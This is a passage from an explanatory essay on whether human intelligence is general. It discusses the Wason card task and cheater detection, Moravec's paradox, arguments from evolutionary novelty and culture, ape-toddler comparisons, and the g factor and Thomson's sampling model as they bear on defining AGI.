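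Familiarity could have caused some of this pattern. Most of the earlier experiments compared familiar social contracts with unfamiliar rules of other kinds, and people may find it easier to imagine a broken rule if they have met one before. Researchers had even suggested that students in London did better than students in Plymouth on a problem about travel to Leeds and Manchester because they were more likely to have made those journeys. Cosmides therefore tested unfamiliar social contracts, and also reversed the order of the exchange. The following table uses the example of lending a car:

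| Rule | Cards to check for a logical violation | Cards to check for a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| If you borrow the car, you fill the tank | Borrowed the car; did not fill the tank | Borrowed the car; did not fill the tank |
| If you fill the tank, you borrow the car | Filled the tank; did not borrow the car | Borrowed the car; did not fill the tank |

Under the second rule, a person looking for cheats will choose logically incorrect cards, so researchers can distinguish a search for cheats from improved logical reasoning. Cosmides ran eight tests to distinguish social contract theory from its rivals, and reports that all eight supported it.

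Cosmides and Tooby (2015) describe social exchange as ancient and common to all human societies, so the effect should also appear outside industrial ones. Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides (2002) tested this with Shiwiar people, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shiwiar participants chose the cards that could reveal a cheat about as often as Harvard students did. This makes schooling an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the mechanism is innate, since people in every society grow up making exchanges.

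### Rival explanations of the result

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn a "permission schema" through repeated experience. This is a set of general rules for situations in which someone must meet a condition before doing something. In one experiment, they used the rule that a sealed letter must carry a 20-cent stamp. Participants unfamiliar with the rule did better when the experimenters gave them a reason for it, which Cheng and Holyoak took as evidence for the schema. Cosmides replied that the added reason had turned the rule into a social contract, with a benefit and a price.

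On both theories, people reason in a specialised way about some subjects, but the theories differ on where the specialisation comes from. Cheng and Holyoak attribute it to a general learning process, which also produces specialised skills such as playing the violin. Cosmides thinks the wider evidence favours an evolved mechanism, but she acknowledges that the experiments did not test how the specialised reasoning develops in an individual. The results can therefore support her account of how adults reason without establishing that this way of reasoning evolved.

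The anthropologist Scott Atran raises another doubt in *A cheater-detection module?* (2001). He notes that people usually fail when they check whether a description is true but succeed when they check whether someone has done what they must do. Performance might therefore depend on whether the task concerns facts or obligations, and cheating is only one way to break an obligation. However, the word "must" alone does not make a problem easy, because it also appears in Cosmides's difficult school-records problem.

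Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto offered a more general explanation in 1995, based on relevance theory. According to this theory, listeners expect a statement to be worth the effort of understanding, and they look for the conclusions that come to mind most easily. The school rule makes people think of a D together with a 3, so they turn over those cards. The beer rule makes them think of an underage drinker, which leads them to the correct cards. Sperber and colleagues also showed that good performance on the task does not require a social contract. They wrote problems without one that brought the forbidden combination to mind in a similar way, and many participants solved them.

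Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) answered that relevance theory did not account for all the effects of a problem's subject matter. They argued that people have one specialised system for social contracts and another for managing hazards, which would apply to rules such as wearing gloves when handling poison. They designed problems on which the theories made different predictions, and reported that the results favoured the specialised systems. They thought that a specialised system takes priority when a problem fits it closely, but did not deny that relevance affects reasoning.

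These experiments leave little doubt that the subject of a problem affects how well people reason about it, but researchers still dispute why. Even if Cosmides's explanation is correct, it would not mean that human reasoning is narrow. Some people solve the abstract version unaided, and many others can understand the answer once someone explains it. A mechanism for detecting cheats would help people with some problems without preventing them from solving the rest.

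### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at board games and intelligence tests, but that it was extremely difficult to give them the perception and movement of a small child. This mismatch between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines is called Moravec's paradox. Tooby and Cosmides write that it surprised AI researchers, who had not expected seeing or tying shoelaces to be so hard. Programs needed a detailed built-in model of their surroundings just to move a few blocks around, and picking up drinks cans was a research problem at MIT.

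On this view, natural selection has been improving vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years. These abilities feel easy because elaborate mechanisms carry them out without conscious effort. Chess and formal mathematics are far too recent for people to have evolved mechanisms for them, so people have to do them slowly and deliberately. Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue in *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness* that intuition hides most of the problems human minds solve. For example, a person who catches a ball is not aware of calculating where it will land.

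Moravec's paradox is good evidence that the human sense of difficulty is unreliable, and it makes it plausible that people have a lot of specialised machinery for seeing and moving. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and say it shows that human generality is an illusion, since most people can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. But these examples show that people's skill is limited, not that they can do only a narrow range of things.

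How hard a task is for machines also depends on how people build them. Early researchers tried to write rules for recognising objects, while later systems learned from large collections of pictures and became much better at it. Human brains did not change in the meantime, so a task's difficulty for machines can't directly measure how specialised people are for it. Showing that people are narrow would require evidence about which unfamiliar tasks they fail to learn.

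### Goals and trade-offs

Pinker rejects general intelligence for a different reason. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so whether a behaviour is intelligent depends on the goal and the environment. A good strategy for winning a basketball game is a bad one for losing it on purpose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.

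He adds that most descriptions of AGI are either circular or mystical. Calling a machine "smarter than humans in every way" is circular unless someone defines "smarter", and the ability to solve any problem would require knowledge that no physical system has. He accepts the *g* factor as a useful summary of test scores, but compares it to horsepower, which measures a car's performance without explaining how the engine works.

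These objections are effective against the idea of an all-purpose power that works regardless of goals and circumstances, but they do not show that a single mind can't pursue many goals in many environments. The same basketball player can try to win or lose, and can learn both sets of rules.

Goldfeder and colleagues draw on ecology to argue that breadth tends to reduce performance in any one area. A plant-eating insect that can feed on several kinds of plant may digest each less well than an insect adapted to one. Generalist organisms carry traits suited to several environments but lack the ideal combination for any of them. Selection therefore tends to favour organisms that closely fit their local conditions. Goldfeder and colleagues think that AI systems and companies in a market face similar pressure.

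Goldfeder and colleagues point to multi-task learning, in which one AI model trains on several tasks. Training on one task can improve performance on another if the two have a common structure. But if they require conflicting changes to the model, improvement on one can make performance on the other worse, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system required to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would do worse on proteins than a specialist such as AlphaFold, which greatly improved protein structure prediction.

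Because of the trade-off, generality has drawbacks, but it can still evolve. A specialist does best when conditions stay the same, whereas an organism that can eat several foods has an advantage if one of them disappears. Humans are unusually generalist. According to Cosmides and Tooby, rapid improvisation allowed people to spread into new habitats and to catch prey that had no time to evolve defences. They also think the drawbacks of such flexibility help to explain why other lineages have not evolved it.

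Goldfeder and colleagues describe one way for a system to reduce what it loses by being general. Some AI models send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters, so different parts handle different tasks. They cite this as a victory for specialisation, which is true of the parts, but the complete model can do more kinds of task than any part can alone.

### Specialised parts and wide abilities

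Even if the mind consists of specialised mechanisms, a person may still be able to solve many kinds of problem. A NAND gate, for example, is an electronic component that only takes two signals and outputs a 0 if both are 1, and a 1 otherwise. Yet engineers can build any digital circuit from enough of these gates, including the processor of a general-purpose computer.

In their 1992 chapter, Tooby and Cosmides write that human achievements show "a generality of achieved problem-solving that is truly breathtaking". They attribute this generality to the number of specialised mechanisms people have. In their account, each mechanism is powerful because it is narrow, and each additional one widens the range of the whole mind. They credit the psychologist William James with an early version of the idea, that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts, not fewer.

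Adding mechanisms would achieve little if each worked alone, because twenty mechanisms could do only twenty kinds of job. If a mind can use any three of the twenty together, there are 1,140 combinations, although many may be useless. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that people deal with unfamiliar situations in roughly this way, by breaking them into familiar elements and treating the combination as new. For example, a person can think of the same man as a heavy object, an animal, somebody's son or someone with beliefs of his own, and apply different knowledge in each case.

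Combining information also creates a danger, because a fact may hold in one place and not in another. "The mushrooms are edible" may be true in one wood, but acting on it three miles away could be fatal. Cosmides and Tooby propose that the mind labels such information to record where, when or according to whom it is true. These labels also let people reason about imaginary situations without mistaking them for real ones. For example, a parent can picture a child reaching for a knife at the edge of a counter, and move the knife before that happens.

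A mind made of specialised parts can often work around the failure of one of them. Under the sodium lamps of a car park, a driver may be unable to pick out a red car by its colour, but can still remember where it is or read the number plate. The driver's ability to find cars is therefore less narrow than the colour mechanism.

Cosmides and Tooby say that nobody can yet fully explain how improvisational intelligence works or how it evolved. They also expect improvisation to stall when a situation contains genuinely new elements, because people would have no suitable mechanism for interpreting them. This could be an important limit on human generality. But a list of ancestral problems is not enough to show where that limit lies, because people can often make a new element familiar by studying it, or describe it in terms of something they already understand.

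## The view that people can master almost any field

People have learned to do calculus, build skyscrapers and send rockets to the Moon. None of these activities existed while the human brain was evolving, so natural selection can't have favoured people for being good at them. Many researchers conclude that the human ability to learn extends well beyond the problems it evolved to solve. This argument from evolutionary novelty and the case for specialisation both start from the fact that the human mind evolved among hunter-gatherers, but they lead to opposite conclusions.

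### The argument from evolutionary novelty

Yudkowsky compares people with animals that build by instinct. Bees make hives and beavers make dams without working out how. A person can look at both and imagine an enormous dam reinforced with an internal honeycomb. Humans share about 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, but they can learn a far greater variety of subjects. Yudkowsky calls whatever makes this difference "general intelligence".

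Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, give another version of this argument in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can swim miles below the surface. People have flown faster and dived deeper in vehicles they designed, although our ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

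Hassabis reasons the same way when he cites the invention of chess. In the remarks The Decoder quotes, he also cites science and Boeing 747s, and calls such achievements incredible for brains that "were evolved for hunter gathering".

These writers are interested in what people can learn rather than what they already know. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited and avoid rush-hour traffic. Some kinds of learning are therefore more widely useful than others, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people are unusually good at the more useful kinds.

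Yudkowsky also explains why one set of abilities might serve many fields. Sailing a ship and working at a forge both require people to organise small steps into larger plans and to correct their movements as they go, though the skills would have looked unrelated to an ancient Greek. If they had nothing in common, it would be odd for people to be better than chimpanzees at both. Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate how much fields share because they can see the differences between ships and anvils but not the workings of the brain.

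How much two tasks have in common varies. Anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one, but a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses is no closer to being able to drive. The argument from novelty shows that people can learn some things for which evolution did not prepare them. The claim that they can master "almost any field" is about the proportion of fields people can learn, so supporting it requires evidence of where they fail as well as where they succeed.

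### Generality without human-level skill

Like Goertzel, Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree. The methods behind AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the best human Go players, also worked for chess and Atari video games. This made them more general than the methods behind the chess computer Deep Blue, but they could not have driven to a shop to buy milk. Mice can learn their way through a maze, and people can learn much stranger things. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal measure of generality.

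Yudkowsky also separates being general from being at human level. People easily assume that the two always go together because humans are the only very general learners they have met. General learning might not need the specialised abilities that people also inherited for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another. A machine without those abilities might learn a wide variety of subjects and still be worse than people at most of them. It would resemble neither an ordinary person nor a person with a disability. A machine could also be more general than people are. For example, people write programs with brains that evolved for other purposes, whereas an AI might be able to give itself abilities designed for programming.

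This distinction matters when people are used as a threshold. Suppose one machine can learn any trade to the standard of a poor apprentice, and another outperforms every expert in fifty trades but can't learn a fifty-first. The first machine has more of the ability that people have according to the argument from novelty, but a test that compares only performance in those fifty trades would wrongly rank the second higher.

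### How such an ability could evolve

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, thought it could not explain human intelligence. In 1870 he argued that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for what he called "savage" life, yet people in such societies had brains almost equal to a philosopher's. Natural selection does not produce abilities before they are useful, so Wallace concluded that a higher intelligence must have guided human evolution.

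Pinker's *The cognitive niche* (2010) answers Wallace without appealing to a higher intelligence. The term "cognitive niche" comes from Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore. Almost every food except fruit is part of an organism that is better off uneaten, so animals evolve speed or armour and plants evolve poisons. People overcome these defences by reasoning about cause and effect, working together and sharing what they know. Prey need many generations to evolve a response to a trap that people can invent in an afternoon.

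Pinker describes how the Yanomamö people of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in burrows several feet underground. The hunters light a slow-burning crust from old termite nests at one entrance, find the other entrances by watching for smoke, and seal them. Once, after digging several holes without success, a man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it. His companions heard the knot knocking underground, dug there and found the armadillo. Hunting this way requires a good deal of physics, geometry and biology, so Wallace underestimated how much intelligence foragers needed.

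This explains practical ingenuity better than it explains algebra. For abstract thought, Pinker proposes that people reuse ideas about space and force, which he calls metaphorical abstraction. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, but also that an inheritance went to Fred and that a meeting went from three to four o'clock. The logic carries over too, since an object that moves is no longer where it was, and if Michael gives something to Lisa, he no longer has it. An object's position behaves like the value of a variable, and a push behaves like a cause, which gives people two of the basic elements of science.

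Pinker argues that such phrases are more than fixed expressions that speakers repeat without thinking of space. Children invent new ones, as when a child asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?" He also cites experiments in which a simple spatial task interfered with people's thinking about time and possession. He accepts that abstract thinking is hard. In most times and places, people have had exact words only for very small numbers, and their untaught ideas of motion resemble medieval physics more than Newton's. On Pinker's account, a few people invented modern knowledge and everyone else can learn it, but only by stretching ideas that evolved for other purposes.

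In 2007, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen made a related proposal about the brain, called neuronal recycling. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for the brain to have evolved a mechanism for reading. Yet skilled readers of very different scripts use nearly the same small area on the left side of the brain, within a region that otherwise helps to recognise objects. Dehaene and Cohen suggest that learning to read converts part of this region to a new use. Arithmetic similarly draws on an older region, also found in monkeys, that handles approximate quantities.

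Recycling leaves traces of the original function. A tiger is equally dangerous facing left or right, so the visual system benefits from treating mirror images as the same object. This would explain why children learning to read often confuse b with d. The theory explains how people can learn skills that evolution did not prepare them for, but it also implies a limit. People can learn a new skill only if some existing circuit is close enough to what the skill requires and flexible enough to change, so they may not be able to learn every skill.

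### General intelligence as an adaptation to novelty

In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa argues that selection favoured general intelligence directly. Ancestral life, he says, was very stable, so specialised mechanisms could handle nearly everything. But occasionally lightning set fire to the bush near a camp, a drought killed the usual food plants, or a flood separated someone from the rest of the band, and selection favoured people who could reason their way out. In his view, general intelligence is itself a specialised mechanism for solving new problems, and it matters so much today only because people have filled their surroundings with new things.

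Kanazawa identifies this mechanism with *g*, the common factor in test scores. He therefore predicts that people with high *g* will be better at evolutionarily new problems but no better at familiar ones, such as detecting cheats or finding a mate. *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content* (Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2011) tested this on 112 students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge, England. The students solved 70 versions of the Wason card problem. Some concerned social exchange ("If you borrow my motorcycle, then you have to wash it"), some physical danger, and others arbitrary rules, such as one requiring diet drinks to be in purple containers.

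Kanazawa's theory predicts a correlation with *g* for the arbitrary rules and none for the other two kinds. Kaufman and colleagues found correlations of 0.25 for arbitrary rules, 0.36 for danger and 0.44 for social exchange, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They warn against reading much into the order, because the arbitrary problems measured individual differences less reliably. But if Kanazawa were right, the correlations for danger and social exchange should have been near zero. The students as a group still did better on these familiar problems than on the arbitrary ones. Both results are consistent with specialised mechanisms making some problems easier for everyone while general abilities help with all of them.

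The theory also has a conceptual problem. *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (Borsboom and Dolan, 2006) points out that *g* describes differences between people, whereas an adaptation is something inside each person. The paper compares *g* to birth weight. Differences in birth weight may help explain differences in health and athletic ability, but birth weight is not a mechanism at work in anyone's body. Similarly, a person crossing a flooded river uses memory and reasoning, not their rank among other people. *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggested* (Penke, Borsboom and colleagues, 2011) rejects the claims that *g* is an adaptation and that it is adapted to novelty.

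A mechanism for solving new problems might still have evolved, whatever its relation to *g*. Kaufman and colleagues doubt that rare emergencies could have produced it, since each would have affected few people. They think complicated and unpredictable situations, including social ones, were common enough to have produced it. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *Evolution of Domain-Generality*, likewise argue that general mechanisms evolved for uncertain and new environments, and that they work partly by manipulating information from specialised ones. Kanazawa calls his mechanism domain-specific, but a mechanism that helps with new problems about fire, food, rivers or anything else is domain-general in the ordinary sense.

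### The objection from culture

About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, and they relied on centuries of mathematics and metallurgy. The achievements cited in the argument from novelty might therefore show what societies can accumulate, but very little about what one mind can do.

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue against Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby. They doubt that anyone could work out in a lifetime all that the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic had to know to survive a winter. The Inuit had to tailor clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They had no trees for firewood, so they burned seal fat in lamps with moss wicks. They had to make bows from driftwood or antler and strengthen them with a web of sinew.

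Two polar expeditions serve as a rough experiment. In 1845 Sir John Franklin led two well-equipped British ships into the Arctic, where they became trapped in the ice near King William Island. Everyone died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and he and his crew survived. Boyd and colleagues conclude that the British sailors had enough intelligence but not enough local knowledge.

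People can also lose knowledge and fail to recover it on their own. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows, but did not know how to make them. They went without these tools for about forty years, even though the streams had plenty of fish, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make them.

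People also don't need to understand a technique to improve it. A hunter might copy the thickness, taper and sinew plaiting of his uncle's better bow, even if only the plaiting makes a difference. If many people copy successful neighbours, good designs can spread and combine without anyone knowing why they work. In Fiji, food taboos keep pregnant women from eating fish that may be poisonous, but the women who follow the taboos give quite different explanations for them.

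Pinker's theory includes teaching, and he notes that a person who shares a skill still has it afterwards. Boyd and colleagues reply that easy copying alone would not make a population better adapted. Copiers avoid the effort of working things out, so they become more common, but as they do, more of them copy other copiers whose information is out of date. In simple models, this continues until copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves. Culture makes the population better adapted only if it also improves the knowledge people copy, for example by letting each generation start from the best bow the previous one made.

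The objection refutes the claim that a clever person could master almost any field without help, but it is much weaker against the claim that people can learn almost any field from others. Amundsen, for example, grew up in Norway and learned from the Inuit a way of life that had taken them many generations to develop. General intelligence includes the ability to learn to solve problems, and being taught is one way of learning. Culture alone can't explain what people are able to learn, since chimpanzees raised among people don't learn algebra.

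Some accounts hold that culture produces the abilities themselves. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* proposes that people build surroundings rich in organised information, and that growing up in them produces skills such as reading and mathematics. On this view, small changes to an ape-like mind, including better attention, working memory and tolerance of others, were enough to start the process. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that advanced human thinking evolved because selection favoured passing on culture efficiently. If so, people might differ from other apes mainly in how well they learn from one another.

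### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this idea against the hypothesis that people simply have more general intelligence. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. The children were too young for school to have affected them, though they had been talking for about a year. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

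Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved, judging which of two quantities was larger and using a stick to reach food. The other six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, understanding a gesture that showed where a reward was and working out what someone had tried and failed to do. If people just have more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same amount on both kinds of task.

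On the physical tasks, the children and chimpanzees both chose correctly about 68 per cent of the time, and the orangutans about 59 per cent. The chimpanzees beat the children at some tasks, including the one with the stick. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74 per cent and both ape species between 33 and 36 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that children start with a specialised talent for social learning, which later gives them the other abilities that apes lack.

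The apes had a disadvantage on the social tasks because they had to interpret the gestures and intentions of a human experimenter. The battery may also miss important differences, since 18 macaques and baboons later scored about as well on it as the great apes. And the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the physical scores compare toddlers with much older animals. The result counts against a uniform human advantage at age two, but the tasks mostly measured what the participants could already do, while the argument from novelty is about what people can eventually learn.

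Even if Herrmann and colleagues are right that humans evolved a specialised talent for learning from others, that talent could let people learn a great many fields, because other people can teach a child about seals, sewing or differential equations.

### Hidden blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues object that people feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots, not because we lack them". People judge their range by the subjects they study and the jobs they do, which are all fields that somebody managed to enter. A field that nobody could enter would have no practitioners and perhaps no name. The astronomer Arthur Eddington described a similar mistake, in which a scientist who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

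People do find some of their own limits. Biologists knew for decades that they could not reliably predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and chess players know that computers beat them. People also find limits by comparing themselves with other animals. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which bats do far better than people, although some blind people learn to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo.

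An apparent limit on human ability can also be a lack of practice. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007 that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, remembered numerals better than university students did. Five numerals appeared on a touch screen until white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee or student then had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for about two-thirds of a second, Ayumu and the students were both right about 80 per cent of the time. When they were visible for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu's accuracy hardly changed, while the students' fell to about 40 per cent.

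Ayumu had practised extensively, however, and the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task, and both reached Ayumu's level. This shows only that people can learn the skill, not that chimpanzees are worse at it or that practice would remove every other human limit.

Tools make human limits harder to define. As Shevlin and colleagues note, even pen and paper extend people's memory enough for complicated arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares credit people with outdoing falcons and whales by building machines. By that standard, people can also play superb chess by writing a program to do it. Goldfeder and colleagues count only what Magnus Carlsen can do unaided, and conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a comparison between people and machines must use one consistently.

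The objection is strongest for problems that people can't even state, since animals and machines may not reveal them either. Nobody can say how many such problems there are, so they give no reason to think human abilities are narrow, but they do make it impossible to justify the word "almost" in "almost any field".

### Whether the argument is circular

Goldfeder and colleagues also call the claim that people can specialise in any field circular. This criticism is fair if "any field" means any field on a list of human occupations. A subject becomes an occupation only when enough people can do it, so it is nearly true by definition that people can master almost any occupation. An intelligent species of bat might list its own occupations, many of which would depend on fine echolocation, and conclude that bats have the general intelligence that people lack.

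The argument from novelty compares what a species can learn with the problems its ancestors faced, so it doesn't need such a list. The test applies to crows and octopuses as easily as to people. Building dams doesn't count for beavers, because they have done it for millions of years, but learning a skill their ancestors never needed would. People have learned many such skills. This still doesn't measure generality, because there is no agreed way to measure how different a new skill is from the old ones.

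Goldfeder and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they write that people adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". If that range includes only tasks that ancestral people faced, then calculus lies outside it and the claim is false. They could widen the range to include calculus, on the grounds that it uses abilities that evolved for something else. But the same is true of everything people learn, so no human achievement could then count as evidence against their claim.

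## The common factor in human test scores

Psychologists who study mental tests call human intelligence general for a different reason, which is that scores on different tests are all positively correlated. They call this pattern the positive manifold, and the *g* factor summarises it. A single ability behind all the tests would produce the pattern and would make human intelligence general in a literal sense, but other causes can produce it too. The pattern also appears in dogs and in language models.

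### Spearman's discovery

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, tested how well 24 pupils at an English village school could distinguish similar pitches, shades and weights. He compared the results with three people's rankings of the children's intelligence. All nine correlations between a sense and a ranking were positive, and they averaged 0.38.

At a preparatory school, boys who did well in classics also tended to do well in French, English and mathematics. Musical ability correlated at 0.63 with classics, but at only 0.40 with the ability to tell pitches apart. The subjects also formed a hierarchy, in which classics had the highest correlations with everything else, followed by French, English and mathematics.

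Spearman suspected that inaccurate measurements were hiding a stronger relationship, so he used a correction:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability means how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. To test the formula, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, while his hits correlated with hers at 0.52. The formula gives 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, which is correct because both aimed at the same bands.

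For the village children, the same calculation gives 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), again about 1. Spearman concluded that whatever the intelligence rankings had in common was the same thing the sensory tests had in common. He proposed that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that each also requires something specific to it. He left the nature of the shared function to later research.

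With so few children, the result was less exact than it looked. If the sensory tests had correlated with one another at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the corrected figure would have been 0.87. But later researchers have repeatedly found positive correlations between mental tests, so Spearman's main observation does not depend on this calculation.

### How to extract the factor

Suppose many people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and memory, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.6. Researchers rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, where variance measures how much people differ. The total variance is then 3. Next, they look for the combination of the three scores on which people differ most. Here the tests are interchangeable, so each gets the same weight:

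first component = (vocabulary + arithmetic + memory) / √3

variance of the first component = (3 + 6 × 0.6) / 3 = 2.2

The 3 in the brackets is the combined variance of the three tests, and 6 × 0.6 is the sum of the three correlations, each counted twice. The variance of a component is called its eigenvalue. The other two components describe contrasts, such as being better at vocabulary than at arithmetic, and have eigenvalues of 0.4 each. The first component therefore accounts for 2.2 / 3, or 73 per cent, of the total variance.

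The figure of 73 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because the first component would account for 33 per cent of the variance even if the three tests were unrelated. The percentage also depends on the number of tests. If every pair correlates at 0.6, the first component accounts for 80 per cent of the variance with two tests, 68 per cent with five and 63 per cent with twelve.

Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. If two tests are related only through the common factor, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the factor. In this example, each test would therefore correlate with the factor at about 0.77, because 0.77 × 0.77 is about 0.6. The factor would account for 60 per cent of the total variance, so percentages from the two methods are not strictly comparable.

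*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and the share of variance accounted for by the general factor, *g*, at 40 to 50 per cent. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *g* factors from different sets of tests correlate with one another above 0.95, and *g* strongly predicts education, job performance and health. This makes *g* a stable and useful summary of test performance. But the methods used to extract it yield a general factor whenever all the tests correlate positively, whatever the reason, so finding one does not explain why the tests correlate.

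### Positive correlations without a single ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many small, unrelated causes could produce Spearman's pattern. Suppose the mind contains 100 independent processes, so that being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at another. Each test draws at random on 60 of them, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 60. Two tests will share 60 per cent of 60 processes, or 36 on average, and their correlation is the shared fraction:

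36 / 60 = 0.6

Three such tests have the same correlations as the vocabulary, arithmetic and memory tests above, so their first component also accounts for 73 per cent of the variance. This does not require any process to take part in every test. With ten tests, the expected number of processes common to all ten is 100 × 0.6¹⁰, which is less than one, yet each pair still correlates at about 0.6.

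The model also reproduces Spearman's hierarchy. A test that draws on 60 processes and one that draws on 30 correlate at √(0.6 × 0.3), or 0.42, while two tests that each draw on 30 correlate at 0.3. Tests that draw on more processes therefore correlate more strongly with other tests, as classics did at the preparatory school.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, objects that Thomson only divided Spearman's general ability into many small general abilities, since any process in the model can help with any test. Tredoux also points out that chance alone does not create the correlations, because Thomson had to assume that the same processes were useful for different tests. The example gives the objection some support, since a person's total strength across all 100 processes correlates with each test at 0.77, exactly as Spearman's general factor would.

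The two accounts still differ about what would happen if part of the mind changed. Damage to one general ability would lower every score, whereas damage to one of Thomson's processes would slightly lower the scores on the tests that use it. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) concludes that the models cannot be distinguished statistically but imply radically different views of how the brain works. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) credits Thomson with realising as early as 1914 that the data did not require Spearman's interpretation.

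A note on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) agrees that correlations can't distinguish a single common factor from Thomson's model, but suggests looking at the scores themselves. If one factor explained performance on three tests, people's expected scores would fall on a line when plotted in three dimensions. In Thomson's model they could fall anywhere. Real scores also contain random error, which would make the difference hard to see.

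Two later theories explain the positive manifold in other ways. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism in 2006, the theory that abilities help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more words and more science from books, and that knowledge makes further reading easier. Abilities that start out unrelated can therefore become correlated by adulthood. Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) resembles Thomson's, but gives a larger role to processes that many tests require, such as controlling attention. Someone who loses track of a problem halfway through will fail it whether it is about words or shapes.

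### Differences between people and what people share

Borsboom and Dolan point out that *g* describes differences between people. This matters more than the cause of the correlations for whether people can serve as a benchmark, because that question is mostly about what people have in common, such as the ability to learn a language or follow instructions.

Yudkowsky illustrates the distinction with flight. Someone trying to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay in the air at all. They would learn little by measuring how fast many pigeons fly and how well they turn, then ranking them by a "Fly-Q". An ability that all pigeons have to the same degree would not affect the Fly-Q, however essential it was to flying. Yudkowsky grants that *g* is some evidence of general intelligence, but thinks the comparison between people and chimpanzees is much stronger evidence.

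A made-up example shows how far a common factor can diverge from breadth of ability. Each of these machines takes tests of law, arithmetic and coding, marked out of 100:

| Group | Scores of its four machines (law, arithmetic, coding) | Correlation between tests | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10, 10, 10; 15, 15, 15; 20, 20, 20; 25, 25, 25 | 1 | 100% |
| Strong | 91, 91, 91; 91, 89, 89; 89, 91, 89; 89, 89, 91 | 0 | 33% |

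The strong machines have no general factor even though each does well in all three subjects, while the weak machines fail every test but have a perfect general factor.

Ilić and Gignac mention a proposal by Gignac and Szodorai to define AGI by the positive manifold rather than by human-level performance. The reasoning is that psychologists find a general factor among people of both low and high ability. But under this definition, the weak machines would have AGI and the strong ones would not. The definition also could not apply to a machine that was the only one in existence, because a correlation requires a group.

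*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality directly, as a system's average performance over a range of tasks. It argues that this doesn't require assuming that a single trait called intelligence causes the performance. For example, an engineer can build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo without believing in a general athletic ability. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, someone still has to decide which tasks to include and how much each counts.

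### General factors in other animals

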